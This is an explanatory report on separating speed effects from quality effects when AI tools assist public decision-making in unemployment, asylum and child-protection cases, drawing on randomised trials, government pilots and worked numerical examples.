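# Separating speed effects from quality effects when AI assists public decisions

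## What an AI tool changes in a public office

Public offices decide very large numbers of individual claims, such as whether a person who has lost a job gets unemployment benefit, whether an illness counts as a disability, or whether an applicant for asylum may stay. Scholars of administrative law call this work mass adjudication. In the United States, agencies decide more cases a year than all the federal courts combined, as Magesh, Martin and colleagues note in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026). Some of these offices now give their staff AI tools that have learned patterns from past records or from large bodies of text, and that produce a score, a summary, a draft or a proposed ruling for the case at hand. Such a tool may make decisions faster, and it may at the same time make them more accurate or less accurate.

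Public employees who decide cases have different titles. Colorado's unemployment office has adjudicators, Nevada's appeals office has referees, and the British asylum system has decision-makers. This report calls them all officers.

### One claim, step by step

An American worker who quits a job and claims unemployment benefit explains at intake how and why the job ended. The office also asks the employer for its version, and the employer may dispute the claim. The officer then mainly has to establish whether the worker earned enough in the relevant period and whether they left through no fault of their own.

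An office can use an AI tool before any officer has opened the file. A risk score estimates, from past cases, how likely something is in this one, such as fraud or harm to a child. If the office sets a cut-off above which it acts, the score becomes a flag. In 2013, Michigan's labour department deployed a flagging model to identify fraudulent unemployment claims. This led to false accusations against more than 20,000 claimants, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000, according to Magesh and colleagues.

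Next the officer reads the file, which takes little time in an undisputed layoff. In asylum cases, interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and the British interior ministry, the Home Office, has piloted a tool that summarizes them. According to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the tool uses a large language model (a program trained on text to generate text), and the officer reads the short summary alongside the usual material.

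The officer also has to look up the rules. The part of Colorado's code that covers labour and employment is nearly 400,000 words long, and federal law takes precedence over it. Asylum officers need the ministry's notes on conditions in each country of origin, which change more often. A second Home Office tool searches these notes. The officer types a question into a chat window and gets the relevant notes with a summary, but must still open the full note before relying on it.

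Often the file does not settle the matter. The worker who quit may have mentioned, in passing, worries about staffing and safety, and the officer must find out whether those worries amount to a legally good reason for leaving. The officer writes follow-up questions to the worker, the employer or both, and the exchange can take weeks. Magesh and colleagues observed Colorado officers and found that many kept their own spreadsheets of questions, which they copied and edited to fit the case. The researchers built a tool to help write these questions. One model proposes topics from the claim, such as an accusation of sleeping on the night shift. The officer picks among them or types an instruction, and a second model drafts questions that the officer can edit, delete or add to.

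The decision and the written reasons come next. Drafting tools can help with these too, and some are used on the office's standard documents instead of on single cases. Indiana's workforce agency uses one to rewrite its unemployment documents in plainer language, and staff review every document before publication, according to WOWO's *Indiana workforce agency uses AI to simplify government documents*. The agency hopes for fewer phone calls, filing mistakes and appeals. If that happens, the gain will appear in work where no officer used the tool.

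After the decision, federal and state quality teams re-examine a random sample of determinations each quarter, checking both the legal basis and the reasoning. AI is used at this stage too. The US Social Security Administration uses it to flag possible errors in disability decisions and to group similar claims for review.

Finally, either side may appeal, and a new officer hears the case. Nevada has built its tool for this stage, and it goes further than the others because it proposes the outcome. The software compares the transcript of the Zoom hearing with relevant cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision, which a referee verifies, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). When the state tested it on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or missed documents. The agency's director said that staff had fixed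 both faults, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, which reported that the rollout was weeks away.

### Minutes, days and queues

One meaning of "faster" is shorter handling time, the minutes an officer spends on one case. Nevada officials said their tool could issue a ruling in five minutes, compared with 10 minutes to several hours without it. But those five minutes cover only the tool's work, and an agency spokesperson told The Nevada Independent that human review can add another 10 to 30. On these figures, the tool could save a referee hours on a complicated appeal but no time on a simple one.

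Waiting time is the number of days between filing a claim and the decision. For disability claims, the Social Security Administration measures it from the date of filing to the date of payment or of the denial notice, including transit and its own quality review. By its count, an initial disability decision took 194.7 days on average between October 2025 and April 2026, down from 229.5 in the same months two years before. For most of that time the file sits in a queue or waits for somebody to reply, so a tool that takes half an hour off the handling of one claim does almost nothing for that claimant's wait unless it also speeds up the queue ahead of them.

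Throughput is the number of cases decided in a given period, and the backlog is the number still awaiting a decision. The Social Security Administration reported that it processed 2.3 million disability claims in fiscal 2025, up 10%, and that its backlog fell from 1.27 million to 830,000 over 20 months, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026). A backlog can also shrink without a rise in throughput if fewer people apply or more withdraw. Home Office figures relayed by EIN, a British information service on immigration law, show that 40,168 people in Britain were awaiting an initial asylum decision at the end of June 2026. That was 56% fewer than a year earlier, although the number who received an initial decision during the year, 115,872, had hardly changed. At that year's pace, the remaining backlog amounted to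 roughly four months of work.

Measuring one backlog can hide growth in another. The Migration Observatory's *The UK's asylum backlog* (2026) describes two main backlogs in the British asylum system, one of claims awaiting a first decision and one of appeals. Its *Asylum hotel numbers remain high as asylum processing cuts one backlog* reports that initial refusals rose from 46,000 in 2024 to around 80,000 in 2025, and that the number of people waiting for an appeal doubled to just under 70,000 in the year to September 2025. The backlog of first decisions shrank partly because refused claims moved into the appeals backlog.

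### Right decisions and the two ways to be wrong

Decision quality is how often decisions are right by a stated reference standard. The standard needs stating because offices use very different ones. American unemployment offices have evaluators score sampled decisions, and a decision passes at 95 points. Nevada's contract with Google required that state workers judge 90% of the recommended decisions correct. Nevada's standard measures agreement with the staff, so a tool can pass even if it misreads a provision that the staff habitually misread in the same way.

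An office can wrongly grant a benefit to someone who is not legally entitled to it, or wrongly refuse one to someone who is. The public bears most of the cost of a wrongful grant, although the claimant may later have to pay the benefit back. A wrongful refusal harms the claimant immediately. A worker whose claim is wrongly denied must appeal while trying to pay rent and feed a family. *Workers Denied*, from the worker-advocacy group NELP, argues that the denial causes hardship even if a judge later reverses it.

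No single official figure covers both wrongful payments and wrongful refusals. The best-known American figure for unemployment insurance is the improper payment rate, which adds overpayments to underpayments and which officials estimate by investigating a sample of about 24,000 cases a year, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Payment Integrity*. The rate does not include wrongful refusals because a refused claimant receives no payment. The Department audits denied claims separately, and NELP calculated from those audits that between 9 and 19% of denials were improper from 2013 to 2023.

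Food stamps, the US programme that helps people buy groceries, have a similar split. The payment error rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, against a threshold of 6% that Congress set, and represented $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments, according to USDA (2026), the agriculture department that runs the programme. The error figures for denied cases are far higher and harder to interpret. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44% of denials are incorrect. The state error rates for fiscal 2024 in the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* tables run from 18.4% in Idaho to 82.3% in Georgia, but these are not rates of wrongful refusal, because they also count procedural faults, which can occur even when the household was ineligible.

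The distinction between wrongful grants and wrongful refusals matters when judging a tool. If a tool makes officers more willing to refuse applications, wrongful grants fall and wrongful refusals rise. The overall share of correct decisions may not change, even though the mistakes now affect different people.

### Why offices want both

American unemployment offices work to federal targets for both speed and accuracy. The table shows four measures from the scorecard that the U.S. Department of Labor publishes for each state. A "nonmonetary" determination is a decision about anything other than past earnings, such as why the job ended.

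| Measure | What it counts | Target |
|---|---|---|
| First payment promptness | First payments made within 14 or 21 days | At least 87% |
| Nonmonetary determination time lapse | Determinations made within 21 days of the office detecting the issue | At least 80% |
| Nonmonetary determination quality | Sampled determinations scoring 95 points or more | At least 75% |
| Improper payment rate | Overpayments plus underpayments, as a share of benefits paid | At most 10% |

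The first three applied to the year from April 2025 to March 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Measures/Programs to be Addressed in the Fiscal Year (FY) 2027*.

Offices have both kinds of target for practical as well as legal reasons. A correct award partly fails in its purpose if it arrives after the claimant has lost their flat. Magesh and colleagues collect some of the worst figures. As of 2017, injured veterans waited an average of five to seven years for their disability appeals to be resolved, and an estimated 7% of them died waiting. When claims surged during the pandemic, the share of unemployment payments made on time fell from 90% to 52%. Error rates can be high too, with estimates of 20 to 40% in the Department of Labor's workers' compensation system. Errors also cause delay, because a wrongly refused claimant who appeals joins another queue and takes up a second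 officer's time.

An office can meet its target for speed and badly miss its target for accuracy. Michigan's unemployment agency made 89% of first payments within 21 days, better than the federal target, but its improper payment rate was 21%, more than double the ceiling, according to figures from the agency's annual report that Michigan Business Network published. The errors might come from bad wage records, fraud or unclear forms, and slower payment would fix none of these. The two figures therefore do not show that Michigan pays too fast to pay correctly.

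### What a randomised trial measures

The same caution applies when an office's numbers change after it introduces a tool. Caseloads rise and fall with the economy, new staff gain experience, and officers who volunteer to try new software may already have been faster than their colleagues. Comparing this year with last year, or volunteers with everyone else, mixes these differences with any effect of the tool.

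A randomised trial separates the tool's effect from differences between cases and officers by letting chance decide which cases, or which officers, work with the tool. The group without it, called the control arm, shows what would have happened anyway. Random assignment spreads hard files and experienced officers roughly evenly between the groups, and more evenly as the trial grows. Researchers can also randomise by time period. In Colorado, Magesh and colleagues randomised by officer and week, so the same officer worked some weeks with the tool and others without it. The Home Office pilots also had a comparison group, but the ministry reported no random assignment and picked the participating units by availability.

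At the end the researchers subtract one average from the other:

total effect = average outcome with the tool − average outcome in the control arm

The outcome may be minutes per case or the percentage of decisions that a blind reviewer judges right, and the tool has a separate total effect on each. If assignment was random, and giving the tool to one group did not affect cases in the other, the difference in outcomes between the groups estimates the tool's total effect, subject to chance error.

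The effect is called "total" because random assignment determined only whether the tool was present. An officer with the tool may have believed a sentence on the screen, skipped twenty pages because a summary existed, or spent longer than usual checking a recommendation that looked odd. These responses occurred only in the arm with the tool, so the difference between the arms combines all their effects. A trial can therefore establish beyond reasonable doubt that a tool raised accuracy by some number of percentage points without showing how.

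Nevada's case for its appeals assistant, published by NASCIO (2025), the association of American state chief information officers, describes two ways the tool could improve decisions. Officials expect it to make the application of the law more consistent from case to case, which would be an effect of the information it shows referees. They also expect that automating the laborious parts of review will let referees focus their expertise on analysis and legal interpretation, which would be an effect of the time saved. If the first happens, the state should worry most about the content of the recommendations. If the second happens, the gain depends on whether managers leave the saved time with the referees or fill it with more appeals. Either could appear in a trial as faster and better decisions, so those results alone would not show which one caused the improvement.

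## Four routes from the tool to the outcome

Nevada officials hope their appeals assistant will make rulings more consistent and give referees more time to think. These are two of four separate routes by which giving an officer a tool can change a person's outcome.

- The suggestion route: the tool changes a decision through the content it shows the officer. A referee reads a proposed ruling, finds it convincing and signs it.
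- The attention route: the tool changes a decision by changing how long the officer spends on that case, or on which parts of it. A referee with a draft already on the screen skips the second half of the hearing transcript and misses an admission by the employer.
- The freed-time route: minutes saved on one case change the decisions on other cases. A referee finishes a simple appeal early and rereads the evidence in a difficult one.
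- The waiting route: faster decisions change outcomes by shortening the wait. A worker wins the same appeal in March instead of June, and keeps the flat.

In a real office, asking whose outcome changed helps tell the routes apart. Suggestion and attention affect the case for which the officer used the tool. Freed time affects someone else, possibly a claimant whose file no software touched. Statisticians call this interference. Waiting may change only the date of a decision.

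Suggestion and attention are harder to separate because they act on the same case. If an officer read the same pages for the same number of minutes as before, and only the text on the screen was new, any change in the decision would have come through suggestion. The change would have come through attention if the officer spent the time exactly as the tool led them to but never took in what it displayed. No office works in either of these ways, though researchers can sometimes get close to one of them by experiment.

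Several routes can operate at once, and their effects may oppose each other. A drafting tool might improve a ruling by citing the correct provision but worsen it by leading the referee to read less of the file.

### Effects and routes

A quality effect is a change in how often decisions are right. A throughput effect, or speed effect, is a change in how many cases an office decides and how soon, along with the consequences of that change. Both are results, while the routes are causes, so separating speed from quality is different from separating time from suggestion. Each route can lead to either kind of effect, as these invented examples show.

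| Route | Possible quality effect | Possible throughput effect |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | Officers adopt a correct reading of the rule on quitting for good reason | Advice to refuse more claims sends more people into the appeals queue |
| Attention | Officers read a disputed statement twice and catch a contradiction | Officers read less of each file and decide more files a week |
| Freed time | Minutes saved on simple claims go into a hard one | Minutes saved on simple claims go into extra claims |
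| Waiting | Officers question a witness before she has forgotten the night in question | Claimants receive their money before the rent is due |

When accuracy changes after an office installs a tool, the cause may be the time officers have for each case rather than the quality of the advice. If accuracy rises only because officers have longer to read, a manager who credits the recommendations and pays for a more accurate model gains nothing from it. If accuracy falls because officers have too little time to check anything, the manager may wrongly blame the advice. Statisticians split a total effect into direct and indirect effects to try to avoid both errors.

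### Three imaginary tools

A tool might correctly copy names, dates and earnings into the office's forms, saving the officer 20 minutes a case, and also display a recommendation that every officer ignores. This tool cannot affect outcomes through suggestion, so its effect depends on how the 20 minutes are used. Officers might spend them on the same file, which is the attention route, or on a harder claim, which is the freed-time route. If the office uses them to decide more cases, people in the queue wait less. If officers go home earlier, claimants notice no difference. Accuracy could therefore rise by several points even though the recommendation influenced nobody.

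A purely clerical tool can also make decisions worse through the attention route. An officer who types in employment dates by hand will sometimes notice that they clash with the dates in the employer's letter. If software enters the dates, the officer may never look at them.

A tool could give a correct recommendation without changing average handling time. The officer reads the whole file as before, forms a view, and only then opens the recommendation. In some cases the officer sees that the recommendation is right and changes the ruling. The gain in accuracy then comes entirely through suggestion.

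This example depends on the officer opening the recommendation last. An officer who saw it first might have spent less of the same 40 minutes on the undisputed wage record and more on whatever point the recommendation raised. Part of the gain would then have come from the change in attention. An unchanged average handling time is therefore weak evidence that a tool works only through its advice.

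A summary that recommends nothing is the hardest of the three to classify. Suppose a tool reduces a 50-page asylum interview to one page and omits an arrest the applicant mentioned on page 37. The officer never reads page 37 and refuses the claim. The tool affected the decision through attention, because it changed which parts of the case the officer read. It also affected the decision through suggestion, because the officer formed a picture of the applicant from a summary that left out the arrest.

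A recent legal opinion on the British asylum tools supports both descriptions. Three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, wrote it for the digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group. They argue that parts of the Home Office's use of AI are likely to be unlawful, according to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*. They stress that the interview summariser and the policy search tool both "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider", whereas an index would only organise existing material. On that view a summary is a kind of suggestion, because the officer weighs sentences the applicant never spoke. The barristers also raise a concern about attention, warning that the tools may filter out crucial information and that officers who rely on summaries without reviewing all the evidence may overlook something they are legally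 bound to consider.

The opinion also distinguishes two legal faults that roughly match the two routes. An officer who believes an inaccurate summary may base a refusal on a material error of fact. One who doesn't read the testimony may fail to take relevant considerations into account. The possible remedies also differ. The barristers argue that the summaries should go to applicants, who could then correct them. They also object that no safeguard requires officers to check the AI's output against the source, although the Home Office's evaluation described such a rule for the policy search tool. That check would make officers read the testimony, but it would use some of the time the summary saved.

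The barristers note that a Home Office pilot found 9% of summaries to be inaccurate. This figure measures errors in the summaries, not how many of those errors an officer would have caught by reading the transcript, which depends on the officer's attention.

One way to classify a particular mistake is to ask which repair would have prevented it. If the officer would have granted the claim after reading all 50 pages, even with the arrest still missing from the summary, the mistake depended on the skipped page. If the officer would have granted it after seeing the arrest in the summary, without reading any more of the file, the mistake depended on the omission. In the example either repair would probably have worked, so the refusal depended on both the omission and the skipped page, and any percentage split of the blame between suggestion and attention would be arbitrary. The cause is clearer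 when a summary wrongly states that the applicant was never arrested and an officer who has read page 37 trusts the summary anyway. More reading would not have helped, so the harm came through suggestion.

### A risk score in Colorado

Randomised trials in American child protection show that a risk score can act in more than one way, even though it looks easier to classify than a summary because the officer sees little more than a number.

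*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial in a large Colorado county. When somebody reports that a child may be in danger, a team of about five officers usually discusses the report the next weekday morning and decides whether to send an investigator. The teams investigate about 30% of cases. The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the chance of entering foster care within two years. That chance was below 0.5% at a score of 1 and 48% at a score of 20. The tool used past records, mainly of the household's earlier contact with the agency, but not the new allegation. Officers could look up nearly all of these records themselves.

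For 17 months from November 2020, the trial randomized by household whether the team could see the score. The analysis covers 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. Teams could ignore the tool, but they recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Seeing the score did not change the overall rate of investigation, but children in the group with the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, or about 0.13 per child against 0.17 in the control arm. Taken alone, the injury result is suggestive, because chance would produce a gap this large about 7 times in 100 if the score made no difference. The evidence is slightly stronger for an index that combines six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with the score, a gap that chance alone would produce a little under 5 times in 100. An earlier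 draft, which relied mainly on children from the trial's first year, put the reduction in injury admissions at 29%. The 2026 version uses the full sample.

Grimon and Mills attribute the improvement to teams choosing better which families to investigate. With the score, teams investigated more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health. Judged by later hospital records, this is a quality effect.

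But the teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often than they had without the tool, so officers were not simply following the score. The researchers give several reasons. What the caller alleges often matters more than the family's history, and some allegations legally require an investigation whatever the score. A family with a high score may also have had a recent visit, which makes another one less useful. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had been investigated in the previous year.

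Grimon and Mills listed time per decision among the trial's primary outcomes in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists publish plans for their trials. They calculated it from time stamps on the teams' notes, but the time stamps were usable for only part of the sample. Discussions lasted about 11 minutes on average, and the score did not significantly change their length. The score therefore freed few minutes, if any, for other children, so the freed-time route is unlikely to explain the fall in injuries. The attention route remains possible, since a team can divide the same 11 minutes differently.

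Grimon and Mills favour an explanation of this kind. They suggest that the score spared officers some of the work of piecing together a family's history from scattered records, so the team could focus on the new allegation and on what had changed in the family. This fits the finding that the gains were concentrated in complicated cases, including those in which the officers' notes expressed uncertainty.

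The other evidence for it comes from the notes that teams typed as they talked. In an earlier draft, Grimon and Mills counted words in these notes. Words about siblings or custody appeared in 59% of the control group's discussions, and the score raised this share by 4.1 percentage points. Words about urgency, the past or a new situation, such as "immediate", "prior" and "new", appeared in 65%, and the score raised this share by 4.3 points. The 2026 version instead uses a language model to compare the meanings of sentences. They again find that the discussions changed, apparently towards information that complemented the score, but they claim only that the notes "suggest" a shift in attention.

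### A risk score in Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports another trial, which covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. The officers were supervisors who decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. In the group with the tool, they saw a risk score alongside the usual case records.

In this trial, foster-care placements and services increased for the children with the highest risk scores and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

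The supervisors acted where the score was high, which could reflect the suggestion route or could mean that high scores made them look harder. A supervisor who sees a 20 might order more checks or spend an extra half hour on the file, and then place the child because of what those checks uncovered. The score would then have changed the decision through attention, and the results would look the same. A record of the minutes spent on each case, broken down by score, could help show which happened. Baron and colleagues' abstract reports effects on placements, services and later referrals, but gives no figure for time per decision.

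The fall in later reports may mean that fewer children came to harm, but it may also partly reflect the placements themselves, since a child in foster care has less contact with the household that prompted the first report. The Colorado trial found no clear change in repeat reports even though hospital visits fell. Grimon and Mills regard repeat reports as a noisy measure because the number of reports depends on who does the reporting.

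### What notes and transcripts can prove

The Colorado teams could see the score only for randomly chosen households, so any systematic difference between the notes on the two groups is an effect of the tool. The notes can therefore show that the score changed what officers wrote down. Concluding that it also changed what they paid attention to requires further assumptions, and concluding that the change in attention protected children requires even more.

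Notes are an imperfect record of attention. One officer types while the others talk, and anything the team considers in silence goes unrecorded. The tool can also directly affect what the officer types. If an officer explains a high score by writing that the family has "prior" reports, that adds a word to the count even if the team would have considered those reports without the tool. The researchers had also planned to measure the attention given to different parts of the notes by counting the characters typed in each, but a long passage may reflect careful thought or just fast typing.

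The choice of words to count also affects the result. When Grimon and Mills let software search the notes for patterns without instructions, it found none, possibly because the sample was too small. They then grouped words according to their theory of how the score might work. In a 2022 addition to their registered plan, they had said they were particularly interested in words suggesting an injury to the child, but the two groups in the earlier draft were about family structure and time. Researchers often refine their measures once they see the data, but doing so makes a p-value of 0.04 or 0.06 for a word count less convincing than the same p-value for an outcome fixed in advance.

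A larger difficulty is that chance determined which households had a score available, but the teams decided what to discuss and for how long. They talk longest about the cases that worry them most. The earlier draft reports that, in the control group, children whose cases took at least 15 minutes to discuss later scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on the harm index than the other children, presumably because they were already at greater risk. Similarly, if children whose notes mention custody later do better or worse than others, the difference may come from the families rather than from the mention.

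The same notes also fit the suggestion route. A team might see a score of 3 next to an alarming allegation, reason that a family with almost no history is suddenly in trouble, write that the situation is "new", and send an investigator. That team has used the score as a fact about the family, which is suggestion. For another team, the score might save ten minutes of searching through old records, which the officers then spend on the allegation. They too write that the situation is "new", so a count of words can't distinguish the two teams.

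Grimon and Mills originally planned to vary whether teams saw the score with an explanation, the score alone, or the explanation alone. For reasons of feasibility, the agency asked them to keep only two groups, one with the score and one without. The extra groups might have shown whether the score itself mattered or whether any reminder of the family's history would have worked as well. For 11% of the children assigned to the score group, the tool was temporarily unavailable when the team tried to use it, and these children fared about as well as the control group. This suggests that trying to check a score does not help by itself, although the technical fault may not have affected cases at random.

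Recordings are better evidence than notes because they capture what everybody said. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of 207 reports from another Colorado county, Douglas, where some teams had access to a similar score. They coded how long each case took and analysed what officers said about the score. Officers paid attention to very high and very low scores and passed over those in the middle. When a score contradicted their own view, they tended to explain it away, for example by saying the tool put too much weight on old history. The researchers found only two cases in which a team changed its decision because of a high score. Grimon and Mills note that the larger Douglas County trial found a small reduction in discussion time.

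Two changed decisions would be a small suggestion effect, but the count covers only changes of mind that officers voiced. If a team sees the score before anyone has given an opinion, the score can influence the decision without anyone appearing to change their mind. The transcripts do show that officers rarely deferred to the score openly. To find out whether a shift of attention protects children, researchers would have to randomly assign the shift itself. They could, for instance, ask randomly chosen teams without a score to spend the first few minutes of each discussion on what has recently changed in the family.

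## Why average speed and average accuracy cannot tell the routes apart

In a hypothetical benefits office, each officer spends 40 hours a week deciding claims. Without an AI tool, an officer decides on average 40 claims a week at 60 minutes each, and 80% are right. With the tool, an officer decides 60 claims a week at 40 minutes each, and 82% are right. At least three different offices could produce these averages, and each needs a different response. A manager who saw only the averages would probably conclude that the tool helps a lot with speed and a little with accuracy, and would leave everything else alone.

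### Offices A and B

The offices differ in situations that the manager has never observed. Let Y(tool, minutes) be the percentage of claims that officers decide correctly, where "tool" is 1 if they have the AI tool and 0 if they don't, and "minutes" is the handling time. The manager has observed Y(0, 60) = 80 and Y(1, 40) = 82, but not Y(0, 40), the accuracy of officers who must work at the faster pace without the tool, or Y(1, 60), the accuracy of officers who have the tool and still take the full hour.

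| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Y(0, 60): no tool, 60 minutes (observed) | 80 | 80 |
| Y(0, 40): no tool, 40 minutes | 74 | 80 |
| Y(1, 60): tool, 60 minutes | 88 | 82 |
| Y(1, 40): tool, 40 minutes (observed) | 82 | 82 |

In Office A, the tool's suggestions add 8 points at either pace, and losing 20 minutes costs 6 points with or without the tool. In Office B, the suggestions add 2 points and the lost time costs nothing. The total effect is 2 points in both, because it is the sum of two changes:

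total effect = [Y(1, 40) − Y(0, 40)] + [Y(0, 40) − Y(0, 60)]

The first bracket is the gain from the tool at a fixed 40 minutes, and the second is the loss from hurrying officers who have no tool. Their sum is 8 − 6 for Office A and 2 + 0 for Office B. Y(0, 40) has opposite signs in the two brackets, so it cancels, and any value fits the observed averages. If Y(0, 40) were 60, the suggestions would add 22 points and the lost time would lower accuracy by 20. A randomised trial with a million claims would measure the 80 and the 82 very precisely but would still not reveal Y(0, 40).

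Calling the first bracket the effect of suggestions also assumes that, at a fixed 40 minutes, the tool does not change which pages an officer reads. The tool could change this, and that effect would belong to the attention route.

Office A should keep the tool and reconsider the pace. If officers with the tool took the full hour again, 88% of decisions would be right, though each officer would decide 20 fewer claims a week. The worst choice would be to conclude from the 2-point gain that the tool barely helps and cancel it while still expecting 60 claims a week. Accuracy would then drop to 74%, and each officer would make 15.6 wrong decisions a week, up from 10.8 with the tool.

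Office B would gain nothing by restoring the hour, and each officer would make 20 fewer decisions a week. It should keep the faster pace and spend its money on better suggestions, the only thing that has raised its accuracy. But its figures cover only 40 to 60 minutes, so they don't show that officers could manage in 20 minutes.

### Office D

In Office D (Office C comes later), the tool does not make any decision more accurate. Officers get 90% of easy claims and 50% of hard claims right, with or without it. They choose their next claim from a long queue, and with the tool they choose easy ones more often.

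| One officer's week | Easy claims (right) | Hard claims (right) | All claims (right) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 30 (27) | 10 (5) | 40 (32) | 80% |
| With the tool | 48 (43.2) | 12 (6) | 60 (49.2) | 82% |

The share of easy claims rises from 75% to 80%, which alone raises average accuracy by 2 points. To check for such a shift, the manager can apply the accuracy on each kind of claim to the old mix. In the old proportions, 60 claims would be 45 easy and 15 hard. Officers would get 40.5 of the easy claims and 7.5 of the hard ones right, for a total of 48 out of 60, or 80%, so the improvement disappears.

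The change in the mix also makes the tool seem to save more time than it does. Suppose easy claims took 40 minutes and hard ones 120 before the tool, and take 30 and 80 with it. The averages are still 60 minutes before the tool and 40 with it. At the old speeds, the new mix would have averaged 56 minutes, so the easier mix accounts for 4 of the 20 minutes saved.

Meanwhile, if 45 easy and 15 hard claims arrive each week for every officer, and the officer decides only 12 of the hard ones, the queue grows by 3 hard claims per officer each week, or 150 over 50 working weeks. Leaving these claims undecided improves the averages but makes the people who filed them wait longer.

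Office D should stop officers from choosing their own cases and report accuracy separately for easy and hard claims. It should also try to reduce mistakes on hard claims, which make up a fifth of the decisions but more than half of the mistakes. Assigning these claims to experienced officers or providing specialist training might help. The tool is still worth having because it lets an officer decide more claims of both kinds without losing accuracy on either, but the office should not advertise it as a quality improvement.

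### A lower error rate and more errors

In all three offices, the error rate falls from 20% to 18%, but the number of wrong decisions per officer rises from 8 to 10.8 a week because officers decide many more claims. To keep the weekly count at 8, an officer deciding 60 claims would have to get 86.7% of them right.

The error rate matters to a claimant whose file is about to be opened, but the appeals office has to plan for the number of wrong decisions. If a steady share of claimants with wrong decisions appeal, the office's new work rises by 35%.

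The effect of the tool also depends on whether new claims keep arriving. Suppose an officer has 1,200 claims to decide and no new ones arrive. Without the tool, the officer takes 30 weeks and makes 240 wrong decisions. With it, the officer takes 20 weeks and makes 216. Fewer people get a wrong decision, but the mistakes reach the appeals office in two-thirds of the time. If new claims keep arriving and the officer uses the tool to decide more of them, the extra mistakes continue for as long as the officer keeps deciding more claims. An office should therefore publish both its error rate and its number of wrong decisions.

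### Scores that combine speed and quality

Correct decisions per hour, an obvious candidate for the single measure managers often want, rises from 0.8 to 1.23 in Offices A, B and D alike, so it cannot tell their routes apart. It also rewards haste. An officer who spent 20 minutes on each claim and was right half the time would decide 120 claims a week and get 60 right. That is 1.5 correct decisions per hour, the highest score so far, but the officer would also get 60 claims a week wrong.

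Another option is the sustained-decision rate, the share of sampled decisions that a quality reviewer upholds. Its meaning depends on what reviewers count as a fault. *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), by John Tuckett, the independent inspector of Britain's borders and immigration system, describes Calibre, the system in which the Home Office records its reviews of asylum decisions. Reviewers score each decision from QS1 to QS5. A decision with only minor errors scores QS1 or QS2 and counts as satisfactory. A decision with one or more significant errors scores QS3. A decision with more serious "fail" errors scores QS4 if the outcome is probably still correct, and QS5 if the outcome is probably wrong or the errors concern matters such as safeguarding.

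In the 12 months to October 2025, 54% of sampled asylum decisions were satisfactory, 40% were unsatisfactory but had the correct outcome, and 6% were unsatisfactory and had the wrong outcome. Accuracy is 54% if it means satisfactory decisions and 94% if it means correct outcomes. A tool that helped officers write tidier reasons could raise the share of satisfactory decisions without changing who receives asylum.

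The Home Office's analysis put the satisfactory share for the same period at 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures. The 8-point gap is four times the accuracy gain in the invented office. A separate check in August and September 2025 found worse results for one type of decision, grants of asylum. Senior caseworkers reviewed 47 of 348 grants and found that 37 of the 47 rested on insufficient evidence and were therefore likely to be incorrect. Tuckett cautions that this was one limited exercise.

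Appeal rates miss wrongful grants, because hardly anybody appeals against being granted a benefit. They also depend on which refusals reach a judge. Judges allowed 39.5% of the 14,117 British asylum appeals they decided in 2025, according to the *AIDA country report on the United Kingdom* by ECRE, a European alliance of refugee organisations. The share of appeals that ended in withdrawal rose from 17% in the first quarter of that year to 42% in the last, mostly because the Home Office withdrew its own refusals.

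Suppose 40 of every 100 appealed refusals are wrong. If all 100 appeals go to a judge who spots every mistake, 40% succeed. If the ministry first withdraws 20 of the wrong refusals, the judge hears 80 appeals and allows 20, so the success rate drops to 25% even though officers decided no better. Even a perfectly accurate appeal success rate would measure only how often certain decisions were wrong, and offices A, B and D could all have the same rate.

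### The British asylum pilots

The Home Office evaluated its two asylum tools, the interview summariser (ACS) and the policy search tool (APS), by comparing average minutes and average quality. Both pilots ran in 2024, each in two decision-making units.

| | Interview summaries (ACS) | Policy search (APS) |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Officers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
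| Officers in the comparison group | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged in the comparison group | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Share of sampled decisions sustained | Similar in both groups | Similar in both groups |

The 23-minute saving applies only to reviewing the transcript. It is a 32% reduction, which implies that the review took about 72 minutes in the comparison group and 49 with the tool. Of the 37 minutes saved on policy research, officers saved about 12 before the asylum interview and 25 while writing the decision.

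Neither figure measures the saving in total handling time. An officer who spent 23 fewer minutes on the transcript could have spent some of them checking the summary or writing a more careful decision, so the whole case might have taken almost as long as before. The pilots therefore don't provide total handling times like the 60 and 40 minutes in the invented office. The logs don't show a gain in throughput either. Despite a saving of 37 minutes a case, officers with the policy search tool logged an average of 5.4 cases each, against 7.1 in the comparison group. This doesn't show that the tool slowed anyone down, because the groups may have worked different hours or kept their logs with different care.

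Officers reported their own times. The Home Office warns that self-reporting may introduce recall errors, and an officer who knows the pilot is meant to save time may also round down.

To assess quality, reviewers used Calibre to check a "dip-sample" of decisions from each group. The ministry did not publish the sample size, so nobody can tell how large a difference might have been described as "similar". No reviewer cited the tools as a reason for rejecting a decision. This is weak reassurance, because a reviewer who notices that a decision omits a fact would not necessarily know that a summary omitted it too.

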